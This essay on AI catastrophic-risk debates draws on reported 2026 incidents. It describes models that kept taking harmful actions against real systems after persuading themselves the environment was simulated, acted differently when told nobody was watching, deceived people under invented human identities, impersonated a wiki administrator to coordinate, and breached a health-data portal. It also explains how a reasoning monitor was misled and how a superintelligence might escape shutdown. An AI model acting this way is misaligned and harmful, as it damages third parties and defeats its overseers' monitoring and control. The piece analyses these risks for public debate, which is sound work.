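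Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

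These results support one prediction by AI risk researchers, that a system can treat other people's property as a means to finish an ordinary task, even without a malicious goal. The theory of instrumental convergence also predicts that a sufficiently capable system would hide its intentions and resist being switched off. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task, and in some cases the models tried to stop. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

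The tests were also unusual because the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products, and Anthropic had instructed them to attack something. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The lower rate is an improvement, but the newer models always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do in a real one.

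Other incidents did not depend on the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) adds that agents in that test invented human identities to deceive people. It also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks, and impersonated its administrator. Anthropic's finding that its models did not coordinate therefore does not hold for AI agents in general.

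In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Australian magazine *Information Age*, the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### From an incident to a catastrophe

The 2026 incidents fall short of loss of control. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a system kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

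People failed to notice what had happened. One of the four Anthropic incidents occurred in January, but the company did not find it until August because an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A much wider search, of 481 million, found no others as severe. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When the company later checked its monitoring, the systems that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor is a weak form of control if a model's reasoning can mislead it, even if the model was not trying to deceive it.

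Most of the damage from AI so far has come from deliberate misuse. In November, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use Claude for fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse, among other things. None came close to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

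A catastrophe would require a system far more capable than those in these incidents, and people would have to be unable to contain it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt that greater capability would transform society directly. They expect AI to be transformative and want evidence on whether it can improve itself without limit. But they argue that how quickly society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them had developed this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They say many heads of AI companies express the view that superintelligence will overcome human and organisational bottlenecks, and they call this view "technological determinism".

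The argument works well for uses that somebody has to adopt. A hospital must buy a system, train its staff and settle who is liable before the system can change anyone's treatment. The argument works less well for trespass. The companies that Claude attacked had not decided to adopt anything, so their slow procedures did not protect them. After an attack, institutions still determine how far the damage spreads and how quickly people recover. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Better backups and faster repairs would limit damage from both criminals and out-of-control systems, and would also address the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes.

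### Will people get a chance to intervene?

Some critics accept that superintelligence may be possible but think people would have many opportunities to prevent a disaster. Richards and colleagues developed this "checkpoints" argument in their 2023 essay by asking how one species drives another extinct. It may compete with the other species for resources, hunt or overconsume it, or change the environment it depends on. None of these applies to AI now. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive.

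That dependence would end only if machines ran the whole chain of production, including mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. People would have a chance to stop at each step towards such an economy, and before letting AI control weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues conclude that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming credible.

Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and consider the later ones unpromising. A machine much better than people at planning and persuasion could obtain money and resources by manipulation, break into weapons systems, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. The most promising checkpoint is therefore the decision whether to build it. But this works only if developers can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could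 build it agrees not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, pointing out that no laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

Their reply about the later checkpoints comes partly from their definition, since a superintelligence that is better than people at nearly everything will outwit them almost by assumption. It is more useful to consider intermediate systems, which are dangerous but still make mistakes and need people to maintain their hardware. The point about a physical economy still largely holds for these systems, because the agents of 2026 attacked software and could not have run a power station's supply chain. However, a system could kill a great many people without outliving humanity.

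The events of 2026 are mixed evidence about the earlier checkpoint. Anthropic let METR study its research before anything irreversible had happened, and had defined in advance what would count as dramatic acceleration. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models more than what it had observed.

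So people did recognise a checkpoint, but they have not yet shown that they will stop at one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside Amodei's calls to slow down. A company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, which is the coordination problem Swoboda and colleagues described.

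### Predictions that have come due

Burrell's criticism of claims that nobody can disprove does not apply to predictions with dates, and the dates of several predictions about AI have now passed.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Geoffrey Hinton, 2016** | AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them. | Wrong about the profession. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. |
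| **Yann LeCun, January 2022** | No model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. | Wrong. Language models could answer such questions by 2023. |
| **Forecasting tournament, 2022** | The chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is 8.6% (AI experts) or 2.3% (people with strong forecasting records). | It happened in July 2025. |
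| **Dario Amodei, March 2025** | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. | Too fast for most of the industry. Even at Google, AI wrote about half of new code in 2026. |
| **Cotra, January 2026** | By the end of 2026, the best model will complete software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. | Much too conservative, in her own judgment seven weeks later. |

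LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is one of the best-known opponents of warnings about extinction. Hinton was not yet a prominent source of such warnings when he made his forecast about radiology. He later said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He conceded a good deal by saying this, because he had advised against training radiologists at all, and they also consult with other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses.

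In these examples, forecasters tended to underestimate what AI could do in a test, but those who predicted when it would take over work expected that too soon. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view, though the sample is tiny and predictions often become famous because they failed. Risk researchers have also underestimated the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up this research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's central estimate is much higher, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3.

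None of these forecasts was about a catastrophe, so a good record on them is little evidence for the last step in the argument. But the earlier steps are testable. "RSI" in Mowshowitz's title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors. If research at the leading companies is no faster at the end of 2027 than in 2026, his warning and Cotra's extrapolation will both have failed a fair test.

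The checkpoints argument also needs a date or a threshold. Richards and colleagues wrote that people would see the danger coming, but if critics can always say that it has not come yet, their prediction is as hard to refute as the one they criticise.

### Two ways to read the same incidents

People who worry about loss of control can cite the 2026 incidents as real failures of autonomous systems, while STS critics can cite them as present harms that organisations suffered because of companies' decisions. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. In Anthropic's case, the company chose to run models without safeguards, an outside firm built the tests, and neither made sure the tests were isolated from the internet. Anthropic believes that isolating them would have prevented the incidents.

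But a more cautious model connected to the same network would also have done no harm, as we know from the internal research model, which stopped. The harm required both the misconfiguration and the model's behaviour. The people who ran the test are therefore partly responsible, but the misconfiguration doesn't explain why some models stop and others continue.

The incidents also fit Parvin and Pollock's account of "unintended consequences". Nobody intended the attacks, but Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in reports on earlier models, so it could have anticipated this type of harm, if not the particular victims. The delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach raises a separate question of responsibility, because people, not an AI agent, failed to disclose it promptly.

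Some critics of the industry already combine the two readings. One is Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who helped start the lawsuits over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In 2024 he predicted that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, than from a malicious machine. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he describes that prediction as "ripening", but still objects to science-fiction scenarios because they don't point towards realistic policy changes.

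### What would change people's minds

Each side could say in advance which observations would count against it. The table suggests some for the links that are still in dispute.

| Link | Should worry a sceptic more | Should reassure a risk researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Models meet Epoch's employee standard on open-ended research. | Progress slows while companies hand more of the research to AI. |
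| **Unwanted behaviour** | A model in ordinary use, with its safeguards on, pursues a goal that nobody gave it. | Several generations of models behave well in outsiders' tests that they do not recognise as tests. |
| **Loss of control** | A company tries to stop a system and needs days to succeed. | Independent teams repeatedly try to get agents past a company's monitoring and fail. |
| **Large-scale damage** | An AI agent disrupts essential services across a country despite efforts to contain it. | Hospitals, banks and governments quickly contain attacks by much more capable systems. |

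Evidence in the last row is the least useful for preventing a disaster because it appears only when the damage occurs, so risk researchers want governments to act on the earlier links. Sceptics can accept this and still ask for measures proportionate to the evidence. The 2026 incidents, for example, are enough reason to require companies to isolate dangerous tests and tell victims promptly, whatever the probability of extinction.

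The material that Anthropic redacted contains some of the evidence that would help settle the dispute about capability. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. Legislators or a regulator could then examine METR's reasoning without publishing details that would help competitors, and the public would no longer have to rely on a company's choice of what to disclose.
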